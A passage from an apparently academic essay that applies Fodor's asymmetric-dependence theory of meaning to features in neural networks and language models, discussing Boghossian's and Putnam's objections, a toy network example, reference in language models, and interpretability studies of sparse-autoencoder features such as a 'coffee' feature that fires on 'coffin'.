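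Fodor could answer that past behaviour is a background condition and not a cause in the sense he intends. Putnam argues that this ordinary sense of "cause" depends on our interests. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people blame the valve and not the absence of a hole elsewhere in the vessel, although the explosion required both. But we can exclude many background conditions without mentioning interests, because they do not vary. A computer's power supply is on whether or not a given feature is active, so it cannot explain why the feature is active for one sentence and not for the next. Someone still has to choose the range of situations to compare. Seager (1993) is harsher, arguing in *Fodor's Theory of Content* that the theory neither selects the proper cause of a token from its many influences nor avoids the absurd result that everything with a cause has a meaning.

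Sometimes the causal link that Fodor's theory uses to fix a word's meaning doesn't exist. In another of Putnam's examples, someone coins "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars. Half a dozen such people exist, but they hide the size of their fortunes and never use the word, so no superbillionaire ever triggers it. They would trigger it if people knew the relevant facts, but we can't say which facts are relevant without knowing what the word means. Fodor could exclude words that have definitions. Putnam replies that we must interpret a language before we can tell which of its words have definitions, so the theory could be applied only to a language we had already interpreted.

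### A world with only one cause

Fodor rejected theories that define content by a favoured situation in which only dogs trigger "dog". Boghossian argues that Fodor's own theory is one of these. Suppose that dogs, foxes and wolves all trigger the symbol, that only dogs and foxes do in one nearby world, that only dogs and wolves do in another, and that there is no nearby world where dogs alone do. The rival property *(dog and fox) or (dog and wolf)* fits these worlds as well as *dog* does, so the presence of dogs in every case doesn't show that the dog link is the basic one. Ruling out the rival requires a world in which dogs alone trigger the symbol. Boghossian concludes that Fodor's theory amounts to the claim that a symbol means whatever causes it in the closest world where it has only one cause.

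Fodor's first reply was that his theory differs from older ones. They held that their favoured situations were possible under the laws of nature, whereas his worlds are all impossible in that sense, because a world in which foxes do not trigger "dog" breaks a law. Boghossian accepts this difference but thinks it changes nothing. Fodor's second reply was that the rival property need not appear in any law. Laws that hold only other things being equal do not combine freely, so a law for dogs and a law for foxes do not guarantee a law for dogs and foxes together. Rønning rightly finds this reply puzzling. Boghossian introduced the rival property to show what would happen without a dogs-only world. If that property is unavailable too, Fodor needs the dogs-only world even more.

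The collapse matters because it brings back the problem of describing the favoured situation. In Boghossian's example, an Australian bird called a currawong triggers the thought "magpie" in someone who believes that there are no currawongs in Australia. It could also do so in someone who trusts the Pope on every subject and has heard from him that the bird is a magpie. A situation in which only magpies trigger "magpie" has to exclude every belief that could have this effect, and there are endlessly many. To confirm that a physical description excluded them all, we would already have to know which physical states are which beliefs. Fodor can reply that such a world need only exist, whether or not anyone can describe it, but an experimenter who wants to claim that every link but one has been broken does have to describe it.

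Fodor's theory also depends on which worlds count as close to ours. In a formulation that Boghossian quotes, Fodor requires that some world in which only cows trigger "cow" be closer to ours than any world in which some non-cows trigger it and cows do not. Boghossian asks, "But closer with respect to what?"

Fodor handled water and its lookalike XYZ by counting the changes needed to reach each counterfactual world. A world in which only H₂O triggers "water" requires one change, which is to make the two substances distinguishable. A world in which only XYZ triggers it requires that change and also a change in people's disposition to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as the local samples. Boghossian objects that the changes may differ in size. Suppose a very slight change to human nostrils would make XYZ stink, but only a major overhaul would let anyone pick out H₂O reliably. The XYZ world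 could then be the nearer one in purely physical terms.

In a passage that Rønning quotes, Fodor answered that a world with more changes is further away only if other things are equal. He therefore wanted to compare each H₂O world with the XYZ world closest to it. Rønning points out that this leaves it unclear which distances count, because the XYZ world could be far from its partner and still be closer to the actual world than its partner is. Fodor's pairing does isolate the change that interests him, in what people are disposed to do once they can tell the substances apart. But a distance measure has to give that change priority over a change in the nose, and the only evident reason to do so is that the disposition concerns meaning.

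### Triggers that cannot be separated

For a long time nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, the two minerals called jade. During that time, anything that stopped either mineral from triggering "jade" would have stopped the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on Fodor's theory, the symbol could not have meant either mineral, because each link depended on the other. It also could not have meant *jade*, understood as covering both, because the link from jade would have failed if either of the others had. On this reasoning, the theory assigns the symbol no content.

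Fodor's own view, stated in 1990, was that if a symbol expresses X and the laws of nature prevent the thinker from distinguishing Y from X, the symbol also expresses Y. "Jade" would then have meant *jadeite or nephrite*. That seems reasonable for jade, and Boghossian is tempted to say the same.

It seems less reasonable in a case that Boghossian invented. He imagines a substance called ABC, which differs from water only in gravitational fields too strong for any human to survive in and check. Traces of ABC exist in our lakes and occasionally trigger "water", so the actual-causation clause does not exclude it. Boghossian considers ABC an impurity, like iron pyrites among gold, and denies that "water" applies to it. Fodor's theory counts it as water. Rønning wonders whether the example makes sense, since ABC would be a physical kind that no experiment could ever reveal. This doubt has some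 force against ABC, but milder versions of the problem are common in trained networks. An image classifier that receives only black-and-white pictures cannot separate two objects that differ only in colour, even if people can easily tell them apart. By Fodor's principle, its features would have disjunctive contents wherever its input did not register a difference.

Better instruments eventually distinguished jadeite from nephrite, but no instrument could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. A test of dependence can decide only between candidates that some possible change would separate. Testing Fodor's later appeal to inferences would require a different experiment, one that examines what a feature does once it is active. In the comments on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one commenter was drawn to the view that no naturalistic relations give determinate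 content, and was also inclined to say that philosophical theories fail all the time, so theories of content are not doing especially badly.

### A cow, a horse and one weight

Putnam's question about which situation one has in mind has an exact counterpart in a network with a single unit. Suppose that a sensor delivers a cue *s*, which is 1 if there is a cow in view, or a horse in fog, and 0 otherwise. The unit computes

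*F* = ReLU(*w* · *s* − 0.5), with *w* = 1.

ReLU, a standard function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When *s* is 1, *F* is 0.5 and the unit is active. When *s* is 0, the sum is −0.5, so *F* is 0. Cows activate the unit, and so do horses in fog. One would like to say that the unit means *cow* and that its responses to horses are errors.

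There are three obvious ways to break the links. Setting *w* to 0 breaks both, because *F* is then 0 whatever is in view. Removing the fog breaks only the horse link, because horses no longer produce the cue. Changing how cows look, so that they no longer produce the cue, breaks only the cow link. This gives two ways to break each link, so applying Fodor's conditionals requires choosing one of four combinations.

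| How the cow link breaks | How the horse link breaks | Which link depends on which | What *F* means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set *w* to 0 | Remove the fog | Horse link depends on cow link only | *Cow* |
| Change how cows look | Set *w* to 0 | Cow link depends on horse link only | *Horse in fog* |
| Set *w* to 0 | Set *w* to 0 | Each depends on the other | *Cow or horse in fog* by Fodor's principle, nothing by the encyclopedia's reasoning |
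| Change how cows look | Remove the fog | Neither depends on the other | *Cow or horse in fog* |

The network is the same in every row, and there are no further facts about it to discover. A researcher who already thought of *F* as a cow detector would find the first row natural, because it treats the loss of the cow link as a failure of the detector and the loss of the horse link as the result of better viewing conditions. The cue itself is another candidate for what *F* means, since it is a proximal cause.

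The first row needs only one rule, not the two that Cummins supposed. If each link breaks in whatever way takes the smallest change, the content is *cow* when removing the fog is a smaller change than setting *w* to 0, and setting *w* to 0 is a smaller change than altering cows. It is *horse in fog* when the order is reversed. If the change to *w* is the smallest of the three, each link depends on the other, and if it is the largest, neither does. So the content of *F* depends on how a change in a weight ranks against changes in the weather and in cattle. The unit stops firing once *w* drops to 0.5, but there is no common scale for comparing that half-unit change with removing the fog.

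The formulation that Boghossian quotes from Fodor avoids this comparison. It compares the nearest world in which only cows activate the unit with the nearest in which only horses do. Removing the fog leads to the first and changing how cows look leads to the second, so the weight no longer matters. But this comparison is hardly better. Counting changes gives a tie, and if farmers discovered a cheap and harmless dye for cows, *F* might come to mean *horse in fog* without any change to the network or its surroundings. The formulation also has trouble with symbols that are truly disjunctive. For the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, one of the two single-cause worlds will almost always be slightly nearer than the other. Taken literally, the formulation then assigns the neuron only the content from the nearer world, even if the two links are unrelated.

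### What a rule for choosing interventions would have to do

A rule that avoided these results would have to distinguish breaking a causal link from removing the cause. If cows became extinct, it could still be true that a cow would trigger "cow". Removing the fog is open to the same objection, since a horse in fog would still activate *F* if the fog came back. A filter that let the sensor see through fog would have the same effect on the cue as removing the fog, but it would also break the link.

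The rule would also have to keep the vehicle working. Setting *w* to 0 disconnects *F* from everything, and an experimenter could disconnect any unit in any network the same way. If that counted as breaking one particular link, every trigger would depend on every other. But *F* has only one connection, so any cut inside the network that breaks the cow link disables the unit. If the rule forbids such cuts, only the last row of the table is left, and *F* means *cow or horse in fog*. That may well be correct for so simple a unit. In a larger network where cows and horses activate a feature through partly separate routes, an experimenter could at least cut one route and not the other.

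Both Fodor and Cummins suppose that the thinker could learn to tell the two animals apart, which suggests a rule based on learning. Given a second cue, such as a mane, *F* could learn to ignore horses, but it could equally learn to ignore cows and keep responding to horses. In people, the outcome might depend on a disposition to use "cow" for animals of the same kind as the familiar examples, which looks very like an intention. For a trained network, one could use the error signal to determine which link breaks. This rule would not mention meaning, because the error signal is only a number that training reduces. However, it might often favour disjunctions, as prediction error did in Bricken and colleagues' toy case. It would also face Aydede's objection that a system which has learned something new no longer has the dispositions that Fodor's synchronic reading is about.

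Whatever the rule is, researchers would have to choose it before deciding what a feature means, and apply it to every link in the same way. They could still check it against simple systems whose contents are not in dispute, because using agreed cases as evidence for a rule does not define the rule in terms of meaning. Without such a rule, they can report a dependence only together with the interventions that produced it. For *F*, they would report that the horse link fails when *w* is 0 and that the cow link survives when the fog is gone.

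## Whether text supplies laws or only frequencies

Fodor's clauses require a law that connects dogs with the feature named "dog". For a language model, this connection has two stages. A dog leads someone to write something, and the text activates the feature when the model receives it. Sceptics doubt that a system trained on text could learn anything beyond statistics. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus, who argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Frequencies play a different part in each stage, so the stages need separate treatment.

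### From text to feature

Once training has ended, a network's weights stay fixed, and the text it receives determines how active each feature is. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but only after the network has computed its activations.) To find out whether a feature would have been active if a sentence had mentioned a fox instead of a dog, a researcher can change the word and run the network again. Since the altered text is the whole situation being considered, Putnam's question about which situation one has in mind is easy to answer here.

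Frequencies matter when training sets the weights. Suppose a model learned from a small collection of texts in which, by chance, every passage about dogs mentioned a Tuesday. No law connects dogs with Tuesdays, but if the model learned the pattern, the word "Tuesday" would activate its "dog" feature, even in sentences nobody has written yet. Training would have turned an accidental correlation in the texts into a counterfactual-supporting link in the network. The link's origin in frequencies is no objection to it, because Fodor's synchronic restriction sets aside how links arose.

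Fodor requires more than a fixed function. A table listing every possible text beside a level of activity would support the same counterfactuals, one text at a time, even if the texts that activated the feature had nothing in common. Fodor's laws connect properties, so something about the texts, such as containing the word "dog" or describing a dog, has to explain why they activate the feature, and the explanation has to carry over to new texts. Trained networks do sometimes generalise in this way. In work that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent still applied the rules of agreement correctly when many words separated the two, which they could not have done just by memorising sentences.

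### From the world to the text

Dretske's theory of information distinguishes a connection that supports counterfactuals from one that is merely a correlation. Cohen illustrates the difference with a thermometer in one of two rooms at the same temperature. The reading matches both rooms, but it carries information only about the room the thermometer is in. If that room had been warmer, the reading would have been higher, whereas a change in the other room would not have affected the reading.

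The same contrast applies to text. Suppose a newspaper prints a daily report of the weather in Oslo, and by coincidence it rains in Oslo and Bergen on exactly the same days. The reports match the weather in both cities, so nobody could tell which city they describe by counting matches. But if Oslo had stayed dry on one of the rainy days, that day's report would have been different, whatever happened in Bergen. The reporters' habits make the link from Oslo's weather to the text lawlike, so a model that receives the reports is connected to Oslo, not Bergen.

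Most writing is much less regular than a weather report. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries a piece of information only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes that information certain. A sentence about a dog in the garden does not make it certain that there is one, so it fails this test. Fodor's theory allows a symbol to have many causes. A novelist's "dog", written with no dog in sight, can still mean dog, provided that novelists write it only because dogs also cause people to write "dog".

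The connection between dogs and people's writing "dog" is a weak sort of law, because hardly any dogs cause anyone to write anything. The phrase "other things being equal" has to cover someone's noticing the dog, having a reason to mention it, telling the truth and using a language the model has learned. Few such conditions are needed for a judge at a dog show, who must record every entrant. For people in general, the law comes close to the claim that dogs make people write "dog" when they choose to write about dogs, and "about" is a semantic word. Fodor could reply, as he did about protons, that a reliable connection is enough whatever sustains it, but casual writing gives little reason to think this connection is reliable.

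The writer's part in the causal link raises another worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories typically aim to explain underived meaning, which thoughts have without any social arrangement. By contrast, the sign "%" means *percent* only because people have agreed to use it that way. If dogs can affect a feature only through people who already mean *dog* by "dog", any content the feature has may be derived from theirs. The theory would then explain how networks get content from people, but not how a network could have content of its own. An explanation of derived content may be enough for a researcher who wants to label a feature.

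Dogs can also affect a feature both during training, when people's writing about them shapes the model's weights, and during use, when an owner types a question about a dog into a chatbot. Millière and Buckner are referring to the training data when they describe the model's indirect link with the world. But Fodor's law is about what causes tokenings, and the weights are the same whether the feature is active or not. On the synchronic reading, the training data explain why the feature responds as it does, and only the owner's question is an instance of the law.

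### The text as a rival to the dog

Even if both stages are lawful, Fodor's clauses seem to imply that a feature means the text rather than the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem in a visual system where dogs can cause the symbol only through a single sensory pattern. Suppose the written word "dog" is likewise the only text that activates a certain feature. If the word stopped activating it, dogs would stop activating it too. But if English speakers all started calling dogs "hounds", dogs would no longer activate the feature, but the word "dog" would still activate it. The dog link therefore depends on the word link, but not the reverse. This dependence holds at a single time, so the synchronic restriction doesn't solve the problem. Foxes and kennels can also activate the feature only through the word, so by the three clauses of 1990, the feature means the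 word "dog".

Dretske's theory also favours near causes. In Cohen's example, the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, because of how doorbells work, that someone is pressing the button. To explain how a belief could be about the bell alone, Dretske proposed that a signal's content is the information that does not follow from anything else the signal carries. In a chain from a dog to a word to a feature, this proposal would again favour the word as the feature's content, if the word carried any information about dogs at all.

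Fodor discussed the problem in 1990. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, report that he gave two reasons why his theory does not assign proximal contents, and they challenge his reasoning. He could reply that no single proximal stimulus links dogs to the thought "dog". People recognise dogs by their look, bark and smell, and could lose any one of these cues and still think "dog" when they met one.

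A model that accepts pictures and text might have a feature that responds to the English word "dog", the French word "chien" and any picture that looks like a dog. A link counts as intact here as long as at least one of its routes works. If the English word lost its effect, dogs would still activate the feature through French text and photographs. So the link from dogs does not depend on any one of the links from the English word, the French word or the pictures. The word "dog" fails as a candidate for the feature's content, because the links from "chien" and from pictures do not depend on the link from "dog".

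The feature means *dog*, however, only if the links from the two words and from pictures all depend on the link from dogs. The encyclopedia's rejoinder is that they do not. The dog link could fail because people stopped using either word for dogs and stopped photographing them, and the words and doglike pictures would still activate the feature. In that case no link is fundamental, and the theory assigns the feature no meaning. The rejoinder assumes that the dog link breaks outside the network. If the feature itself stopped responding to all three stimuli, their links would fail along with the dog link, as Fodor needs. The content of the single unit with the cow and the horse also depended on whether the link broke inside or outside the network.

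Another rival is the property of being anything on the whole list, whether "dog", "chien" or a doglike picture. The encyclopedia mentions that a symbol could mean some complex function of everything that comes between dogs and the symbol. The list passes the test that the word "dog" failed. Dogs can activate the feature only through something on the list, so they would stop activating it if the items on the list did. But those items would still activate the feature if dogs no longer led to any of them.

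Fodor could object that a list like this is endless and does not define the kind of property that appears in laws. This is plausible for human perception but less so for a network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are finitely many possible texts of 1,000 tokens (about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹), and the weights determine exactly which of them activate a given feature. A better objection is that these texts may have nothing in common except that they activate the feature, in which case the proposed law is only the tautology that texts which activate the feature activate it.

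Robustness is a firmer reason to exclude the list. A robust symbol must sometimes occur without the thing it means, but in normal operation the feature is active only when something on the list is present, so a feature that meant the list could never be wrong. If robustness is one of the theory's conditions, as it is in Aydede's version, it also excludes the single word in the earlier example. So Fodor can resist the conclusion that features are about text. But that does not show that they are about dogs, and unless he can justify breaking the dog link inside the network, his theory does not determine what they mean.

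### Whether a language model's words refer

A related debate concerns the words that models produce. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) compares two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants trace one in the sand by chance. Luke, a logic student, sends the other as a text message after reading a one-sentence article that made the same claim. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants have not said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel.

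Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the name, drawing on Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke held that a name refers to its bearer because a chain of uses leads back to that person, whatever the present speaker believes. The strings in a model's training data have such histories, so a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model has no experience of the man and no access to the history of his name.

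Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled whether language models' words refer. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Small children seem to have such intentions without being able to describe them. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to send sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models because Izzy has a human mind and could have the intentions that are in doubt for a model.

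Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke's chains were never purely causal, because Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot explain reference. An explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O and not to something else has to cite a difference between them. History distinguishes H₂O from XYZ, its lookalike on Twin Earth, because only H₂O figures in the history of the English word. But it doesn't distinguish H₂O from oxygen, which also figures in that history because every sample of water contains it. Appealing to ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water", seems to require beliefs and intentions, because chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment and speakers must pick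 out the right uses to defer to. Ostertag concludes that there is no easy argument that models refer, not that they cannot.

Fodor's theory does better with oxygen. Oxygen in the air does not make people think "water", so oxygen as such has no link to the symbol. Present dispositions can therefore distinguish two candidate meanings that history does not.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to reference in general. Other philosophers have tried to do without the intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design can replace them, since engineers build models to continue the patterns of past usage, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for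 any view on which models only inherit their references. Models seem able to introduce new names, which have no history to inherit, for example for parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters.

The debate is about words, and it does not carry over directly to features. Speakers passed the name "Peano" to one another until it reached the training data, but a direction in a network's activation space has no such history because it did not exist before training. Anyone who says that the feature inherits the reference of the word that activates it must assume that the feature is about what the word refers to and not about the word.

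### History and present dependence

Fodor also cannot simply add inherited history to his theory. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of something that happened before he read the article, but the synchronic restriction counts only his present dispositions, and those might have been exactly the same if the name had come down to him from someone else. Suppose that a computer generated random numbers and by chance produced the weights of an existing language model, making a network counterpart of Swampman. The two models would respond identically to every text, and every dependence inside one would also hold inside the other. In 1994 Fodor held that Swampman thinks about water as we do. By that reasoning, the accidental model's features would have the same contents as the original's, whereas on the purely historical view they would refer to nothing.

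The actual-causation clause of 1990 gives history a role, but only in ruling out candidate contents. If both dogs and the word "dog" have caused tokenings, the history of what caused them does not show which link depends on which.

The two approaches can also disagree about a single model. If people began calling beeches "elms" tomorrow, a model with fixed weights would still respond to the word "elm", but beeches would now be what led people to type it. On a historical view, the feature that responds to the word would still be about elms, at least until the new usage had a history of its own. If only present links count, a link from beeches would have replaced the one from elms. Fodor's suggestion that experts can sustain the link between elms and a layman's "elm" fits this second view, because the experts have to be sustaining it now.

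### Structure that mirrors the world

Some researchers have looked for a connection with the world in how a model's activations are arranged. On the theory Williams examines, internal states can represent a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For instance, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses this pattern as a map.

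Language models contain similar patterns. In a study Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to models trained only on text. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the layout of the activations matched a standard three-dimensional chart of colours to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark found dimensions along which a model's activations ordered historical events by date.

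Williams argues that such a match is not enough for representation, because matches are easy to find. If neurons differed slightly in hue, someone could pair them with objects so that relations among the hues mirrored relations among the objects. The hues still wouldn't represent the objects, because no process in the brain responds to them. For a match to count, the system must exploit it. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system's success at its tasks must depend on how well those relations mirror the relations among the objects.

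The colour study illustrates the problem. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words mirror the similarities between colours, and a model that tracked only the statistics would end up with much the same layout. The statistics resemble the colours because people see colours and talk about them, whereas the two rooms are at the same temperature by coincidence. The colours are a distant cause of the layout and the word statistics are a nearer cause, so the problem of proximal causes arises again, this time for a whole structure rather than a single word.

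There is some evidence that models use internal relations of this kind. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that models answered a question about the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to their activations, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while a model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this mechanism explains at most part of how models answer such questions. Chen and colleagues shifted models' activations away from the correct coordinates of a city and found that the models became worse at naming the country it was in. As Williams notes, they did not test the rival explanation that the models relied on which place names tend to occur together.

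Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model represents countries' actual capitals or the cities most often mentioned with them. Texts often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the capitals or the most frequently mentioned cities, and see which change improved its performance more. They would first have to decide what counts as good performance. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write. Williams thinks that a model's training history determines which standard applies, and that training on human ratings can give it the task of answering truthfully.

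Exploitation concerns what a structure does inside the model, whereas Fodor's theory concerns what activates a feature. A model could exploit an accurate map of cities even if every point depended on the city's name. But Williams's experiment separates the world from the statistics by using cases where the two differ, and any test of whether a feature depends on dogs or on the word "dog" would have to do the same.

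### What would make the world link a law

Text can give a model a lawlike connection with the world. If an electronic thermometer writes its reading into a file every minute and a model receives the file, the temperature affects the model's features about as reliably as it affects the thermometer. The law holds as long as the power is on and the cable is connected, and these conditions can be stated without mentioning meaning. Human reporting can come close to this where rules fix what people must record, as in a ship's log or a hospital chart. But such a law covers only what the practice covers, so a model that received every ship's log ever written would have a good connection with the weather at sea but a poor one with dogs.

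Images do not depend on a writer's choice of words. A camera records a dog through light and lenses, so the link from dogs to images would survive if everyone began to call them "hounds". An uploaded photograph still depends on someone's decision to take it, but footage from a camera that runs all the time does not depend on anyone's decision to record the dog. The proximal-cause problem remains in both cases, because dogs affect the feature only through pixels.

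Feedback from action would do more, because it lets a system check one cue against another. Williams mentions SayCan, in which a language model controls a robot that can find a sponge and wipe up a spilled drink when told about it. Suppose such a robot has a "sponge" feature that activates when its camera shows a yellow block. The robot picks up the block, its gripper sensors register something hard, and the feature switches off. The yellow appearance then activates the feature only until a better test contradicts it. If manufacturers started making grey sponges instead, the robot might still find them by squeezing things, so the link from sponges to the feature could survive the loss of a visual cue.

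This is much closer to the dependence Fodor described than anything a single word could provide. A critic could still propose that the feature means *looks or feels like a sponge*, but would have to explain why the feature switches off for something that looks like a sponge but feels like wood. The correction must also happen while the weights stay fixed, with the gripper's reading as a new input. If the robot had to be retrained to stop mistaking the block for a sponge, Aydede's objection about changed dispositions would apply.

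## What makes features fire: activation records and altered inputs

Researchers have to find out what triggers a feature before they can ask which triggers depend on which. They can run text through a model and record where the feature is active, or alter a text in one respect and see whether the feature responds differently. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did both with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used existing sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had written the features' labels. They wanted to check Anthropic researchers' claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, including the claim that many of its features respond to the same subject in several languages.

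### Coffee, coffins and "coff"

One feature in layer 18 is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, it was active on "coffee", "espresso" and similar words, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It was also active on German and Japanese translations of the passage. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino, and the feature's average activation rose with each level. When they amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

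A translation changes the spelling but keeps the subject, so it can show which of the two a feature responds to. The German passage is a weak test, because "Espresso" and "Arabica" look the same in both languages and "Kaffee" resembles "coffee". The Japanese passage is much better evidence, because its script shares no letters with English. The link between coffee and this feature therefore does not depend on one string of letters.

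A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". There are three ways to read this feature. It could mean *coffee*, so that its response to "coffin" is an error. It could mean *coffee or coffin*, or it could stand for the letters "coff". The readings predict different responses to altered inputs:

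| Word in the text | *Coffee*, with errors | *Coffee or coffin* | The letters "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Espresso" | Active | Active | Silent |
| "Casket" | Silent | Active | Silent |
| "Sarg" (German for coffin) | Silent | Active | Silent |
| "Coffer" | Perhaps active, as a further error | Silent | Active, if the model splits the word after "coff" |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the feature stands for the letters. The funeral sentence supports this conclusion, because suppressing the feature changed the word but not the subject. The paper's description of what activates the feature is less consistent. It first lists coffee-related terms and also "coff", but later lists "coff" instead of those terms. If "espresso" does activate the feature, the feature must respond to more than the letters.

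If the feature responds only to the letters, then coffee and coffins both activate it through the same cue, as the cow and the horse did in the one-unit network. The letters are therefore the strongest candidate for its content under Fodor's 1990 clauses, as the word "dog" was for a feature that no other text activated. If the letters are its content, its response to coffins is not an error.

Another layer-18 feature is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on "exposure" in sentences about noise, new ideas and a photographer's camera settings. Its activation on the photography sentence could be an error, a response to one of several things the feature means, or a response to the word itself. Phrases that describe exposure without using the word, such as "breathing in asbestos" and "the amount of light that reaches the film", would help separate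 these cases. If the feature stands for the word, neither phrase should activate it. If its content is disjunctive, both should. If the label is right, only the asbestos phrase should. German would also help, since the word for photographic exposure, "Belichtung", isn't used for exposure to asbestos.

Suppressing this feature made the model write about the "way a picture looks" instead of exposure. It also changed some advice about chemical experiments, from wearing protective glasses to pouring chemicals carefully. Neither version of the advice that Ronge and colleagues print contains the word "exposure", so the feature may affect more than that word, but one pair of outputs is weak evidence.

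The third case is a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, which was also active on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Steering the feature affected words containing "mor" in general. Error seems the least likely explanation, because "morsel" and "Morocco" share only the letters "mor", although a network's errors may differ from a person's. "Casablanca" and the French "Maroc" would test whether the feature responds to the country or the spelling, since both concern the country and neither contains "mor".

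Since steering is a wild cause, none of its results can settle what normally activates these features.

### How far to trust a label

Ronge and colleagues found several kinds of failure, though they picked their examples by hand and do not estimate how common such failures are. A feature labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on "coffee" alone but did after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, they also wrote a list of ten terms to suit its label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more strongly than the other four.

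Activation on a single word can also be misleading. Every feature checked that responded to "cappuccino" was active only on its middle piece, "app". These features may be responding to that letter string or to the whole beginning of the word, since the model has already processed the letters before "app". Running "application" through the model would help distinguish the two.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) is a more systematic study that used first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. It examined 36 sparse autoencoders and all 26 letters, which makes 936 pairs. What the autoencoder had learned closely matched "starts with this letter" in only 5% of the pairs, and was typically nearer to "has this letter near the start". The usual way of scoring descriptions hid this difference because it uses a test sample with equal numbers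 of tokens from each group, which does not penalise a description for being too broad. On such a sample, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56.

The effects of altering an input can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that when researchers change a text's meaning in a controlled way, the change in active features does not match the change in meaning that people perceive. Replacing "coffee" with "espresso" may therefore switch other features on or off, so a researcher who wants to attribute the effect to one property of the text has to try several replacements.

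### Silences and mixtures that the autoencoder produces

Some odd triggers come from the autoencoder, not the language model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of Google's model Gemma 2 that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses, but it did not fire on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

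On "short", the second feature represented "starts with S" in place of the first. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's tendency to name the right first letter. Removing it made no significant difference once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction. They call this substitution "feature absorption", and they found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

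A toy case shows why this happens. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known signals and trained an autoencoder with four features on them. When the signals occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second signal, present in 5% of cases, occur only with the first, present in 25%. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each signal would average 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features for these two. If the second feature represents both signals and the first is inactive whenever the second signal is present, the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the reconstruction is just as good. The autoencoder learned this second arrangement because training rewards low activity.

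For Fodor's theory, "short" looks like an exception to the law that words starting with S activate the feature. The exception has nothing to do with poor conditions, although one could attribute it to other things not being equal. The model had the information about "short" and used it, but the unit that the researchers had chosen as the vehicle did not register it. A different choice of vehicle, such as the two features together, would remove the exception.

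Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a different distortion that arises when an autoencoder has too few features to represent every signal separately. They trained an autoencoder with one feature on two signals. When the signals were independent, the feature learned only the first. When the second occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of those cases, the feature's direction included about a quarter as much of the second signal as of the first. This mixture is slightly wrong in every case, but it lowers the average error. When the two signals occurred together less often than chance would predict, the feature included a negative amount of the second.

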